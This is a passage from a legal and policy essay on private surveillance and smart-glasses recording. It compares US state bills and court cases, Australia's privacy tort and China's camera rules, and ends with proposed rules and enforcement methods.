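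| Illinois biometric act | Applies only if software scans her face | Applies only if software scans her face |

In most of the country, a man may film a clothed adult in a public place and post the footage with her name, as long as he doesn't lie about her or repeatedly follow her.

### The right to record

A state can't close this gap by banning people from filming one another, because the First Amendment protects much of the recording that people do in public. In 2007, Boston police arrested Simon Glik under Massachusetts' wiretap law after he used his phone to film officers arresting another man on Boston Common. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), a federal appeals court held that he had a clearly established right to film them. Several other appeals courts have recognised the same right, though it doesn't allow people to physically obstruct the police. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the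 question.

Secret recordings of conversations get less protection. Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover videos, challenged Oregon's notice rule because it wanted to record people there without telling them. In 2023, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck the rule down. The panel reasoned that the rule depended on what was being recorded, partly because it has an exception for recording police on duty, and courts rarely uphold such rules.

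A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in January 2025, in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*. The majority held that Oregon's rule doesn't depend on the subject or viewpoint of a conversation, so the state only had to show that the rule was closely fitted to a significant interest. That interest was letting people know when they are being recorded, so that they can choose to say something else or nothing. Reporters could still record openly, take notes and describe what they had heard. The dissenting judges thought the rule covered too much speech in public places.

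This ruling gives legislators a usable model because it shows that courts can uphold a duty to give notice before recording a conversation, at least when the law still allows people to film the police. However, the ruling binds courts in only nine states, and it doesn't establish that a state may require notice before filming without sound on a street, where a camera may record hundreds of people and notifying each of them would be impossible.

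### What California's bill would have done

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1130, the most ambitious of the 2026 bills, in August. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), covered wearable devices that can record or transmit sound or video.

| What the bill would have banned | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Recording someone with a wearable device, without explicit consent, in a part of an office or shop where that person reasonably expects privacy | $1,500 fine, a year in jail, or both |
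| Disabling a recording indicator | The same |
| Making or selling a wearable recorder without an indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby, from 2028 | $2,500 for each knowing violation |
| Making, selling, buying or using technology to disable an indicator | $2,500 for each knowing violation |

The tampering rules responded to a trade in disabling the light on Meta's glasses. Consumer Reports, a consumer group that supported the bill, told legislators that people were offering to do this for as little as $60. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's second-generation glasses shut off the camera when they detect that the light is blocked, and that in July the company announced measures against people who destroy the light.

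The bill would have helped Nina less than its supporters might suggest. A café is a place of business, but she would still have had to show that she reasonably expected privacy at her table, which is nearly the same as what existing law requires. The bill would have protected her in the café's toilet. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the standard was unclear even for a doctor's waiting room. That complaint was reasonable, because someone who misjudged the standard could have gone to jail.

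The bill's definition of "capture" also excluded temporary processing if nobody stores the data or sends it to another person. Glasses that identified Nina on the device and then discarded the picture would not have "captured" anything, although the wearer would have learned her name.

Business groups had raised other objections, and the legislators accepted several. The final text dropped a provision in the June version that would have let victims sue. It also exempted work headsets and ordinary headphones, and protected manufacturers from criminal liability merely for making the device. Assistive technology for disabled people was also exempt from the recording offences.

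Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, reports that Newsom considered the definition of a wearable recorder too broad and pointed out that California already bans recording people without consent in private spaces. In his veto message, which Sataua quotes, Newsom accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but warned that including some smartwatches could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences".

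He was right about the definition. A smartwatch with a microphone is a device worn on the body that can record sound, so from 2028 it would have needed an indicator that people nearby would notice. His argument about duplication is weaker, because the laws he cited don't require a recording light or stop anyone from selling a kit to disable one. Existing law does cover much secret filming in changing rooms, although Consumer Reports doubted that glasses worn in plain sight count as a "concealed" camera.

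The bill passed its final votes 57 to 14 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate, exceeding the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. But California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor for decades, and its two-year session ended in November. Senator Reyes, who wrote the bill, didn't tell Sataua whether she would try again.

### Louisiana's notice law and Pennsylvania's light

Louisiana did pass a law, the Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026). Its definition is much narrower, covering only a "wearable eyeglass recording device", which avoids Newsom's problem with smartwatches. A participant in a direct conversation may not use such glasses to film and record or transcribe it unless all participants have been "specifically notified", a phrase that closely resembles Oregon's.

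The bill was originally stricter and required everyone's consent, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026). Louisiana otherwise allows recording with one party's consent, so even a duty to give notice is a considerable change. A man who approaches women to film their reactions now has to tell them first, which would spoil most of these videos.

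For Nina, the law would cover the chat but not the conversation with her friend, because it exempts anyone who records a conversation without taking part in it. Louisiana's older wiretap law may still apply to that conversation. The new law also exempts background capture in public places, public meetings, recordings of police on duty, and recordings made to preserve evidence for a court case.

Some of Louisiana's other exceptions are odd. People may make "recordings or transcriptions" in their own place of business or vehicle. California's legislators had heard about a woman who realised during a waxing appointment that the beautician was wearing Meta glasses. In Louisiana, a beautician who recorded a customer in her own salon could argue that she needn't tell the customer. The exception for a person's home covers "videos and recordings", but those for businesses and vehicles omit "videos",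 so the customer could reply that only sound is exempt. Voyeurism law might still apply either way.

The remedy may be the act's weakest part. There is no fine or prison sentence, so the victim has to sue, and she must show actual damages from recording "and dissemination". Under a literal reading, a woman has no claim if a man secretly records her but the recording never leaves his phone. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), an official summary, has "or" in place of "and", which would allow her to sue over the recording alone, but courts apply the wording of the act. Nina could at least point to the post, and to her lost job if her employer dismissed her. The law took effect on 1 August 2026.

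Pennsylvania already requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, and House Bill 2603 would require smart glasses to have a light that shows when they are recording. The bill would also forbid users from disabling the light and require shops to inform buyers about the state's recording laws, according to its sponsor, Joe Ciresi, in Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights* notes that no national rule requires such a light, so a manufacturer could drop it from its next model.

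Accounts of the bill disagree about consent. Littlechild (2026), in *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*, reports that wearers would need specific permission to record anybody. PhotoWorkout's *Pennsylvania Wants Smart Glasses to Flash a Recording Light* describes a narrower ban on recording people without their "actual knowledge" when the indicator is missing or disabled. Ciresi's summary mentions no general permission rule, which fits the narrower account better. Under Littlechild's account, a tourist filming a street would need permission from everyone recorded, even if the glasses had a working light.

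A House committee advanced the bill in October 2026. According to Sataua, that version also prohibited devices from using biometric data to identify anyone other than their users. This would protect Nina from being identified by a wearer who isn't recording, which neither a light nor a notice can prevent. However, according to BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses*, the bill as introduced covered any wearable device that can record or transmit data, which is at least as broad as the definition Newsom rejected. The bill has probably lapsed anyway. Pennsylvania's session was nearly over, and according to The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session* (2026), proposals that fail to pass have to start again next year.

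### Bartone v. Meta

Buyers of the glasses have used consumer law against the manufacturer. On 4 March 2026, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and its eyewear partner, Luxottica of America, in a federal court in California. They argue that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers, because contractors in Kenya were watching some of the footage to help train Meta's AI.

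The complaint draws on an investigation by two Swedish newspapers and describes a man who left his glasses on a bedside table. His partner came in and changed her clothes, unaware that the glasses were recording, and the footage went to the contractors for labelling. Meta replied that recordings stay on the user's device unless the user shares them, that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, and that it takes steps to filter the material. Meta says its terms and privacy policies disclose this.

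The claims include false advertising, fraud, breach of contract and violations of the two states' consumer protection laws. Bartone and Canu want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the glasses. They seek damages and an order that could change how Meta sells and operates the glasses. By April the court hadn't ruled on the merits.

Consumer law fits the buyers' complaint well, since a company that advertises privacy should be able to back up that claim. But the woman in the bedroom didn't buy the glasses or rely on the slogan, so she wouldn't belong to the proposed class unless she also owned a pair. She could benefit from an order that stopped contractors from viewing such footage. If Meta only had to rewrite its advertising, the glasses would keep recording her.

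### Australia's privacy tort

Australia has taken almost the opposite approach to California's, with one general legal claim that isn't tied to any device. Since 10 June 2025, a new schedule to the Privacy Act has let people sue for serious invasions of privacy. The main part of the act mostly regulates organisations and exempts people's personal and household affairs, but the new claim can be brought against a neighbour or a stranger.

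The person suing has to establish five things:

- The defendant intruded on her seclusion, for example by watching or recording her private activities, or misused information about her.
- Someone in her position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy in all the circumstances.
- The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.
- The invasion was serious.
- The public interest in her privacy outweighed any competing public interest, such as free expression.

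Nina doesn't have to prove any damage. An Australian court may consider the place, the defendant's purpose and the technology he used when deciding whether she could expect privacy. A judge could therefore find that she accepted the risk that people at the next table would overhear her, but not that someone would record her with a pair of glasses and broadcast it to her employer. American courts can also draw that distinction, as the court did in *Sanders*, but only within the limits of older definitions. It is uncertain whether an Australian judge would consider two short clips serious enough.

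Defences include consent, legal authority and a reasonable belief that the invasion was necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. Another defence covers proportionate steps to protect people or property, which should include most doorbell cameras that homeowners point at their own front path. Journalists, police and people under 18 are exempt in various circumstances, so the tort does not apply to a 17-year-old who films a classmate.

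Carelessness isn't enough. Maria didn't mean to harm an innocent man, and she would be reckless only if she knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification. So in Australia too, Daniel would do better to sue for defamation.

Courts can award damages, but the part for distress and punishment is capped, initially at A$478,550. They can also order an apology, a correction or the destruction of recordings. Injunctions may be the most useful remedy because they can stop a publication before anyone has seen it, although most people filmed by a stranger discover the video only after it has gone online. In one of the first rulings, *Kurraba Group v Williams* (2025), a property developer and its chief executive asked a New South Wales court to restrain a man who was campaigning against them and had published material that included the executive's wedding photographs. The judge thought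 the privacy claim strong enough for a temporary order, but did not make a final finding that the man had committed the tort.

A lawsuit is also expensive, and Nina would need to know whom to sue. She normally has to sue within a year of learning about the invasion of her privacy.

### China's rules for camera owners

Chinese law limits where people may put cameras. The State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Public Security Video and Image Information Systems*, in force since 1 April 2025, govern cameras in public places. Local governments build the systems on main roads and squares, while the operators of places such as shopping centres, stations and hospitals build their own. In other public places, only a person or organisation responsible for security there may install a camera, and only if public safety requires it.

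A private person therefore can't fix a camera to a lamp post to watch the street, whatever he plans to do with the pictures. In Europe, Ryneš could at least argue that his interest in protecting his house justified filming the footpath. The Chinese regulation also bans cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, public toilets, changing rooms and anywhere else in a public place where they could intrude on someone's privacy. Whoever runs such a place must inspect it and report any camera found there to the police. This duty is sensible because guests can't easily find a camera hidden in, say, a smoke alarm.

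A shorter rule covers homes. An owner who installs a camera in a non-public place must not endanger public safety or infringe other people's rights, and may not unlawfully share or publish footage that involves public safety, privacy or personal information. The ban on sharing and publishing would probably have covered Maria's post. The police can punish violations, so a person like Daniel wouldn't have to pay for a lawsuit, but he would depend on officers being willing to pursue a dispute over a parcel.

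Neighbours can also sue. In a case that China's Supreme People's Court published as a model in 2022, a Shanghai resident installed a doorbell with face recognition that could film the home of a neighbour about 20 metres away. He said it was for security. The court ordered him to remove it but refused the neighbour's claim for compensation. The English judge in Fairhurst's case similarly ruled against Woodard's driveway camera but accepted the pictures from his doorbell.

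The regulation that sets these limits on private people also supports the state's much larger network, so the limits don't mean less surveillance overall. Operators must cooperate when police or other authorities lawfully request footage. The police enforce the rules on private cameras and are also among the main users of public ones, and no independent regulator oversees them to protect the people filmed.

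The regulation also deals with installed equipment, and a pair of glasses isn't installed. China's Personal Information Protection Law has its own exemption for personal and family affairs, so Nina would have to rely mainly on the Civil Code, which forbids filming another person's private activities without consent. A Chinese court would then have to decide whether a conversation in a crowded café is private, which American courts also find difficult.

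## What binding rules on private monitoring should contain

Louisiana's notice law covers camera glasses but not phones, and China's regulation covers a camera on a wall but not one on somebody's face. Anyone can get around either of them by changing equipment. A legislature that wants to do better has to decide what its rules should depend on, and it has five main options:

- Place: the law bans recording in listed places, or wherever people reasonably expect privacy.
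- Device: the law sets conditions for one kind of equipment, such as glasses with a camera.
- Act: the law treats capturing, identifying, publishing and acting on a recording as separate steps with separate conditions.
- Relationship: the law looks at who is watching whom, such as a former partner, a neighbour or a citizen watching an official.
- Duties on makers and platforms: companies must build in safeguards or refuse certain uses, whatever their customers want.

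### Five cases to test them on

Good rules would restrict doorbell cameras that point into a neighbour's garden, camera glasses worn in a gym's changing area, and a face search that a commuter runs on a stranger from his train. They would still allow a woman to secretly record her partner's threats and a passer-by to film police officers making an arrest.

| Line drawn by | Doorbell on a garden | Glasses in a changing area | Face search on a stranger | Victim recording threats | Passer-by filming police |
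|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Restricts it if gardens count as private | Bans it clearly | Misses it, since a search can happen anywhere | Bans it by mistake if she is at home | Allows it in the street |
| Device | Misses it if the rule covers only wearables | Stops glasses but not phones | Misses a search on a laptop | A compulsory light could give her away | A light does little harm, but a ban would |
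| Act | Can limit continuous capture | Needs a list of places too | Restricts it directly | Lets her record and go to the police | Allows filming and publishing |
| Relationship | Suits a dispute between neighbours | Misses it, since they are strangers | Misses a single search | Protects her if a court can tell who is abusing whom | Protects him, since officers hold public power |
| Makers and platforms | Can mask the garden by default | Helps only if someone notices the light | Works well if a company runs the search | Fast removal could destroy her evidence | An officer's complaint could bring the video down |

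Rules about place work well when everyone can tell where the boundary is. TechNet (2026) wrote to California's legislators about their bill on wearable recorders and described two people who couldn't tell. One films a family card game in a doctor's waiting room and catches another patient in the background. The other is recording his commute when he passes a fitness studio that weighs its customers on the pavement. TechNet wanted the bill to list specific circumstances, as the state's voyeurism law does, and to drop the phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy". A list would give people clear warning. But unless it included waiting rooms, it would exempt someone who deliberately filmed the patients there as well as someone who caught them by accident.

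Rules on private monitoring protect the home most strictly, but the home is often where a victim of abuse most needs to record. California makes an exception for people who record their own conversations to get evidence of certain crimes, including domestic violence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1130* (2026), which the governor vetoed, would have extended the exception to wearable recorders. Any ban on secret recording needs a similar exception.

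Most of the state bills on smart glasses in 2026 concerned schools, and Utah enacted one, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators' eyes*. These bills regulate a device in a particular place, where teachers can enforce the rules, though a pupil can still film with a phone. A rule about devices makes most sense when it covers a feature of the device itself, such as a recording light.

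The relationship between two people matters most when their monitoring is otherwise the same. Two partners may secretly record each other in the same flat with the same model of phone, he to control her and she to prove that he threatens her. Only their history and what each does with the recordings distinguish the two cases. Judges already weigh these factors in stalking cases, but doing so takes time, and an abuser can present himself as the victim.

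The rules should probably be organized mainly by act, because a recording that is harmless in itself can become harmful when somebody adds a name. JURIST's *Invisible Panopticon*, an opinion piece on camera glasses, describes a stranger in smart glasses who approached a young man in Massachusetts and apparently knew who he was and what he did for a living. The video then went online. Many other people had presumably seen the young man's face that day without learning anything about him. Such encounters may become common, since Meta reportedly plans to add face recognition to its glasses. Three US senators questioned that plan in a letter described in EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026).

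A law built around acts would still need elements of the other four options, including a list of places where nobody may capture anything, a rule on repeated watching based on the relationship between the people involved, and duties on the companies that make identification possible.

### Is new law needed at all?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubts that smart glasses need their own rules. In the foundation's *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues that critics made similar complaints about phone cameras, and before that about cameras themselves. Every US state has a law on recording conversations, and courts that ban filming can apply the ban to glasses as easily as to phones.

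At its strongest, this argument supports laws about conduct rather than devices. A man who films in a changing room does the same harm with a phone, a camera pen or smart glasses, and a law against the filming will still work when the next gadget appears. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026) cites a provision of the state's civil code that makes people liable for offensively trying to capture someone's private or family activity with "any device" if they would have had to trespass without the device. Legislators don't need to amend that provision to cover smart glasses. Laws about one device can also burden people who use it for good purposes, such as blind wearers whose glasses identify objects and warn them of hazards.

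Existing law does not cover much of this conduct, including filming without sound and, in most states, face searches by private people. The trespass rule may not protect a neighbor's garden either, because a doorbell camera often records what its owner could have seen from his own front step.

Ambrose also proposes treating accessories that block the recording light like signal jammers, which US communications law bans, or number plate covers, which many states prohibit. This is a good idea, but it would need a new law, because the jammer ban covers radio interference and not a sticker over a light. The foundation's summary of the article also calls for comprehensive federal privacy legislation, so the dispute is narrower than the article's title suggests.

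The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* makes the opposing case, that the usual legal test weakens without anyone changing the law. American courts have asked since 1967 whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. As cameras spread, people expect to be on camera, so the test protects them less. The article quotes an Indiana court's remark that such expectations "continually undermine themselves". *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) gives the worry some support, because the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera but limited the ruling to technology that was not in general public use.

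However, the Indiana remark and *Kyllo* both concern surveillance by the state, and the erosion is uneven. Nearly everyone has carried a camera phone for well over a decade, yet no judge would accept that people in changing rooms should now expect to be filmed. The test seems most likely to weaken in cafés, waiting rooms and shared gardens, where expectations were never firm. A list of protected places would help prevent this, because a court wouldn't have to ask what people there expected. TechNet asked for such a list to protect businesses from vague liability, but the list could also protect bystanders.

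The Atlantic Council wants a federal law to close three gaps by covering images that a device analyses without sending them anywhere, giving rights to bystanders as well as customers, and letting people make companies delete their data. The first two changes would help the stranger on the train. Deletion is difficult because a company asked to erase every picture of a bystander might first have to run face recognition on everyone's recordings to find her. Requiring companies to delete only the recordings she can identify would avoid this.

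The article also warns that a federal law could cap protection and weaken the stronger rules in Illinois and California. This may be the more important dispute, because Congress could pass the kind of general law Ambrose favours and still leave people in Illinois with fewer rights than they have now.

### Watching back

Some people would rather spread the power to watch than restrict it. In *The Transparent Society*, the science fiction writer Brin (1998) called for "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens are watched but can also watch the authorities and one another. His later essay, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, compares society to a restaurant where diners rarely eavesdrop because others would notice and think badly of them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, diners would feel they had more privacy, but anyone could press an ear to the paper without being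 caught. Brin thinks privacy laws work like the screens because they also hide the watchers.

Brin's best argument is that if the law lets people film only the powerful, someone has to define who is powerful, and he expects the powerful to do it in their own favour. A police force might well argue that an ordinary constable is a private person.

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Schneier (2008) objects that an equal exchange of information doesn't produce equal power. A police officer who sees a driver's identity card can search databases, create a record or put the driver on a watchlist. The driver can do very little with the officer's card. Schneier compares power to an exponent on the value of information. If two people each learn 10 units about the other, the one with an exponent of 1 gains 10 and the one with an exponent of 2 gains 100. This is a metaphor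 and nobody has measured the exponents, but it explains why sharing everything could leave the weaker side further behind.

Schneier supports filming officials. He describes Erik Crespo, a teenager who used an MP3 player to secretly record a New York detective questioning him about a shooting. The detective later denied under oath that the questioning took place. Prosecutors then reduced their offer to Crespo from 15 years in prison to seven, and separately charged the detective with perjury.

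In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave that name, from the French *sous* ("under"), to watching from below. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King. In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and screens in the shops and streets of a large Canadian city to see how people would react. Passers-by mostly accepted the filming. Shop staff often objected, especially in places such as casinos and jewellers that had the most cameras of their own. They relented when the wearer seemed to be under orders to film or unable to take the device off.

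These were performances, and nobody counted the reactions. Passers-by in 2001 may also have enjoyed the novelty of a wearable computer. But the performances do show a weakness in watching from below, which may reach the least powerful person in an organisation first. Clerks referred the performers to managers, managers to head office, and head office to its insurers, so the cameras mostly recorded shop workers.

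Mann and colleagues themselves doubted that universal watching would help the weak, and thought it might serve those who already hold power. Mann (2016) uses the word "co-veillance" for peers who watch one another. The distinction is useful for legislators because the reasons for protecting a passer-by who films an arrest do not apply to a commuter who looks up a stranger. The passer-by is filming officers who hold public power, and disputes about what officers did often come down to their word against somebody else's.

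Brin's restaurant example also supports rules on devices, perhaps more than he intended. Diners can shame an eavesdropper because they see him lean over. Someone wearing camera glasses can record them without leaning over, and he keeps a permanent copy. A noticeable light on the glasses would let diners see that he is recording.

### Norms that follow context

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers a way to decide which kinds of monitoring are acceptable without first classifying everything as public or private. In Nissenbaum's view, every social setting has norms about information, and a practice violates privacy when it breaks them without good reason. She describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that limits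 still apply when people are in a public place.

*Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a toll road. A collector who takes cash sees a car for a few seconds and soon forgets it. An electronic tag identifies the car, links it to a credit card and adds the journey to a permanent database. The driver is on a public road in both cases, but with the tag the information goes to different people on different terms. A neighbour's glance over the fence differs in much the same way from a doorbell camera that stores continuous footage of the garden.

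The norms can also require openness. Members of parliament vote openly because they answer to the public, even though citizens vote in secret so that nobody can bribe or threaten them. By the same reasoning, a police officer should accept being filmed while making an arrest, but could reasonably object to it at a family dinner. Judging by what someone is doing at the time answers Brin's question about who counts as powerful better than a list of powerful people would.

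Critics often complain that Nissenbaum's theory favours whatever people are used to. She partly accepts this, but replies that a broken norm is a reason to examine a change closely and sometimes to welcome it. That reply is needed for cases like the abuse victim's recording. Couples usually expect their conversations to stay private, but that norm exists to support trust, and a man who threatens his partner has no claim to its protection.

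Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that judges applying the theory would have to choose an older setting to compare with the new one, identify its norms, and decide whether a breach served a good purpose. Each step leaves room for argument, and Diamantis predicts that companies would gradually win most of these arguments because they can afford better lawyers and appear in court repeatedly. The prediction isn't based on a count of cases. The objection has less force between two neighbours, who usually lack these advantages, but they too would struggle to know the law before paying for a lawsuit. The theory therefore seems more useful to people who draft rules than to judges who apply them.

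### Harm to people who never meet the owner

Most of the harms discussed so far have had one victim. *The Public Harms of Private Surveillance*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, considers what happens to a whole neighbourhood when cameras, plate readers and motion alarms monitor its streets and residents post unverified accusations online. It accepts that these devices can make people feel safer, help them know what is going on and perhaps deter crime. But they also let some residents decide who belongs there. People who expect to be treated with suspicion may stop walking through, and they have no customer rights against the camera company because they have no contract with it.

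The article proposes a remedy in tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs other than breach of contract. A court would identify the harm to the public, then decide whether the interference was reasonable and whether a particular person or company can be held responsible. Legislators could use the same steps to write a statute.

Keller (2024), in *Eavesdropping*, traces the precedent for treating watching as a public wrong to the earliest definitions of public nuisance, which also covers blocked roads and foul smells. Keller argues that courts could apply this precedent to devices that are always listening.

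Assigning responsibility is the hardest part. A woman who walks to work and back along a street with 40 doorbell cameras passes a camera 80 times a day. No single owner has done her much harm, and suing all 40 would be absurd. A company that connects the cameras, stores the clips and runs the neighbourhood app is a much better defendant, because it decides how the system works.

Froomkin, in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, similarly compares surveillance to pollution, which also harms other people. He would require anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces to publish an impact statement first. This would be pointless paperwork for a homeowner with one doorbell, but a company about to switch on face recognition in millions of doorbells could reasonably be required to publish how it expects this to affect the people who walk past.

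### A check before publication

The rule for police was that someone should check an alert before anyone takes an irreversible action. Among private acts, identifying people and publishing material about them are the hardest to undo. A stalker who has learned a woman's name can't be made to forget it, and deleting a post doesn't delete other people's copies. JURIST describes a man who secretly filmed a British woman and, when she asked him to take the video down, asked her to pay for its removal.

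The earlier test for when a review is worthwhile also applies to an accusation like Maria's. Suppose a phone call to the courier would expose 60% of false accusations and wrongly dissuade her from making 5% of true ones. A false accusation does 100 units of lasting harm, a true one brings 5 units of benefit, and the call and the delay each count as a loss of 1 unit. Then the call is worth making unless more than about 96% of such accusations are true. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very different to justify posting first.

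Deciding who should do the checking is much harder, since Maria would be reviewing her own post. A moderator at the neighbourhood app could reject it, but would see only the clip and caption that misled the neighbours. Reviewing every accusing post this way would cost a lot and add little evidence, as in the police reviews that relied on the same blurred still.

Apps could more simply change what people post first. They could blur faces by default and hold for a day any post that accuses an identifiable private person, while asking whether the poster has contacted the courier or the police. An immediate danger, such as a missing child, would justify an exception. Maria could still tell her neighbours at once that a parcel had disappeared from a porch at ten past three, without showing anyone's face, and this provisional post would give them most of the useful warning.

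A delay harms speech even when the post eventually appears. A video of an arrest may matter most while the person is still in custody, and a day's wait would give an officer time to prepare an explanation. Apps should therefore publish recordings of officials at work immediately. In the United States, a law that forced apps to hold truthful posts would probably fail in court, because judges are very reluctant to let the state block speech before publication. An app can adopt the delay voluntarily, but it might lose users to one that doesn't.

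Fast removal avoids the delay, but it has to be very fast. Suppose half of the people who will ever see a local post see it in the first six hours, and half of the rest see it in each six-hour period after that. The share who have seen it after t hours is then 1 − 2^(−t/6).

| Time until removal | Share of viewers who have already seen it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% |
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 94% |
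| 48 hours | 99.6% |

On these assumptions, a two-day deadline would do almost nothing for Daniel's reputation among his neighbours, although it could stop new people from finding the post years later. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request, but only for intimate images published without consent. The deadline is more useful there because such images can circulate for years.

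Intimate images and strangers' phone numbers or home addresses are also relatively easy to judge, because a moderator can usually recognise them without finding out what happened. An accusation of theft is harder to judge, because a thief will demand its removal as firmly as an innocent person would. A platform that can be fined for leaving up a false accusation, but not for deleting a true one, will tend to delete both. The partner who made the threats could use the same procedure to get his victim's recording removed.

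A better rule for accusations would let the platform hide the face and stop further sharing while it asks the person who posted the clip to respond. The platform should keep the original for a court or the police. If it removes the post, it should have to give reasons, and restore the post if the complaint turns out to be false.

Face search is more promising, because a check can happen before anyone is identified. A search company could require a live picture from the customer and return results only for the customer's own face. This would still let people find stolen pictures of themselves, and it would stop the commuter on the train. But if a stranger kept following a woman, she would have to ask the police to identify him, and they might not take her seriously. Journalists would also be unable to use face search to identify people. The law could allow searches for a documented purpose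 with a second person's approval, though that would work only if the approver was willing to refuse.

### Who should enforce the rules

Criminal penalties suit acts that are serious, deliberate and easy to define, such as filming in a changing room or secretly tracking a former partner. Police can demand records that identify an unknown offender, which a victim can't easily do alone. The danger is that the law defines an offence too vaguely. The California Legislature's cost estimate for SB 1130 cites court figures showing that only 7% of misdemeanour cases go to a jury trial. Most people charged under an unclear rule about waiting rooms might therefore plead guilty or have the charge dropped, and the courts could take years to settle what the rule meant.

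Private claims work when the victim knows who harmed her and can afford to sue. A fixed minimum award helps because the distress of being filmed is hard to value in money. However, a man could also sue his partner for secretly recording his threats. The law should give her a defence that a judge can apply at the start of the case, before the lawsuit exhausts her savings. If a doorbell camera films a neighbour's garden, a cheap way to get an order to turn the camera would be more useful than damages.

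Victims can complain to a regulator for free, but a regulator can't investigate every doorbell camera, and Britain's has already told people not to expect action against home cameras. Regulators' time is better spent on companies, where one decision can affect millions of devices.

Product rules take effect before anyone is harmed. Campaigners TechRadar interviewed for *We stop thinking about the data that we're giving away* want companies to accept strict limits on how they use recordings. One of them, Catharina Doria, would require audits before a product goes on sale, as with medicines. Full drug-style approval seems excessive for every pair of earbuds with a microphone, but it would be more reasonable for glasses with face recognition. Testers could check whether passers-by notice the recording light and whether the glasses can identify a stranger.

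A ban on kits that disable recording lights is the easiest product rule to agree on. Ambrose supports one, and TechNet told California's legislators that it did not object to making sellers liable, as long as the law applied only to those who acted knowingly.

The resulting rules could look like this:

| Conduct | Rule | Main enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Secret filming in a changing room, toilet or treatment room | Ban, whatever the device | Criminal penalty |
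| Repeatedly tracking or recording one person | Ban if it causes fear or serious distress | Criminal penalty and a protective order |
| A fixed camera on a neighbour's garden | Turn it away or mask the garden, and switch off the sound | Quick court order |
| Identifying a stranger by face | Suppliers must refuse without consent or a documented, approved purpose | Product rule and regulator |
| Publicly accusing a named private person | Take reasonable steps to check first | Private claim |
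| Selling kits that disable a recording light | Ban on knowing sale | Product rule and regulator |
| Recording threats against oneself | Allow, and allow sharing with police, lawyers and courts | Early defence to any claim or charge |
| Filming officials at work in public | Allow, including immediate publication | Claim against anyone who unlawfully prevents it |

The rule on face search has the largest gap, because a stalker who runs the software on his own computer doesn't need a supplier. The law could make it a crime to identify a person in order to harass or threaten them, but police would usually discover the search only after the stalker had used the person's name.
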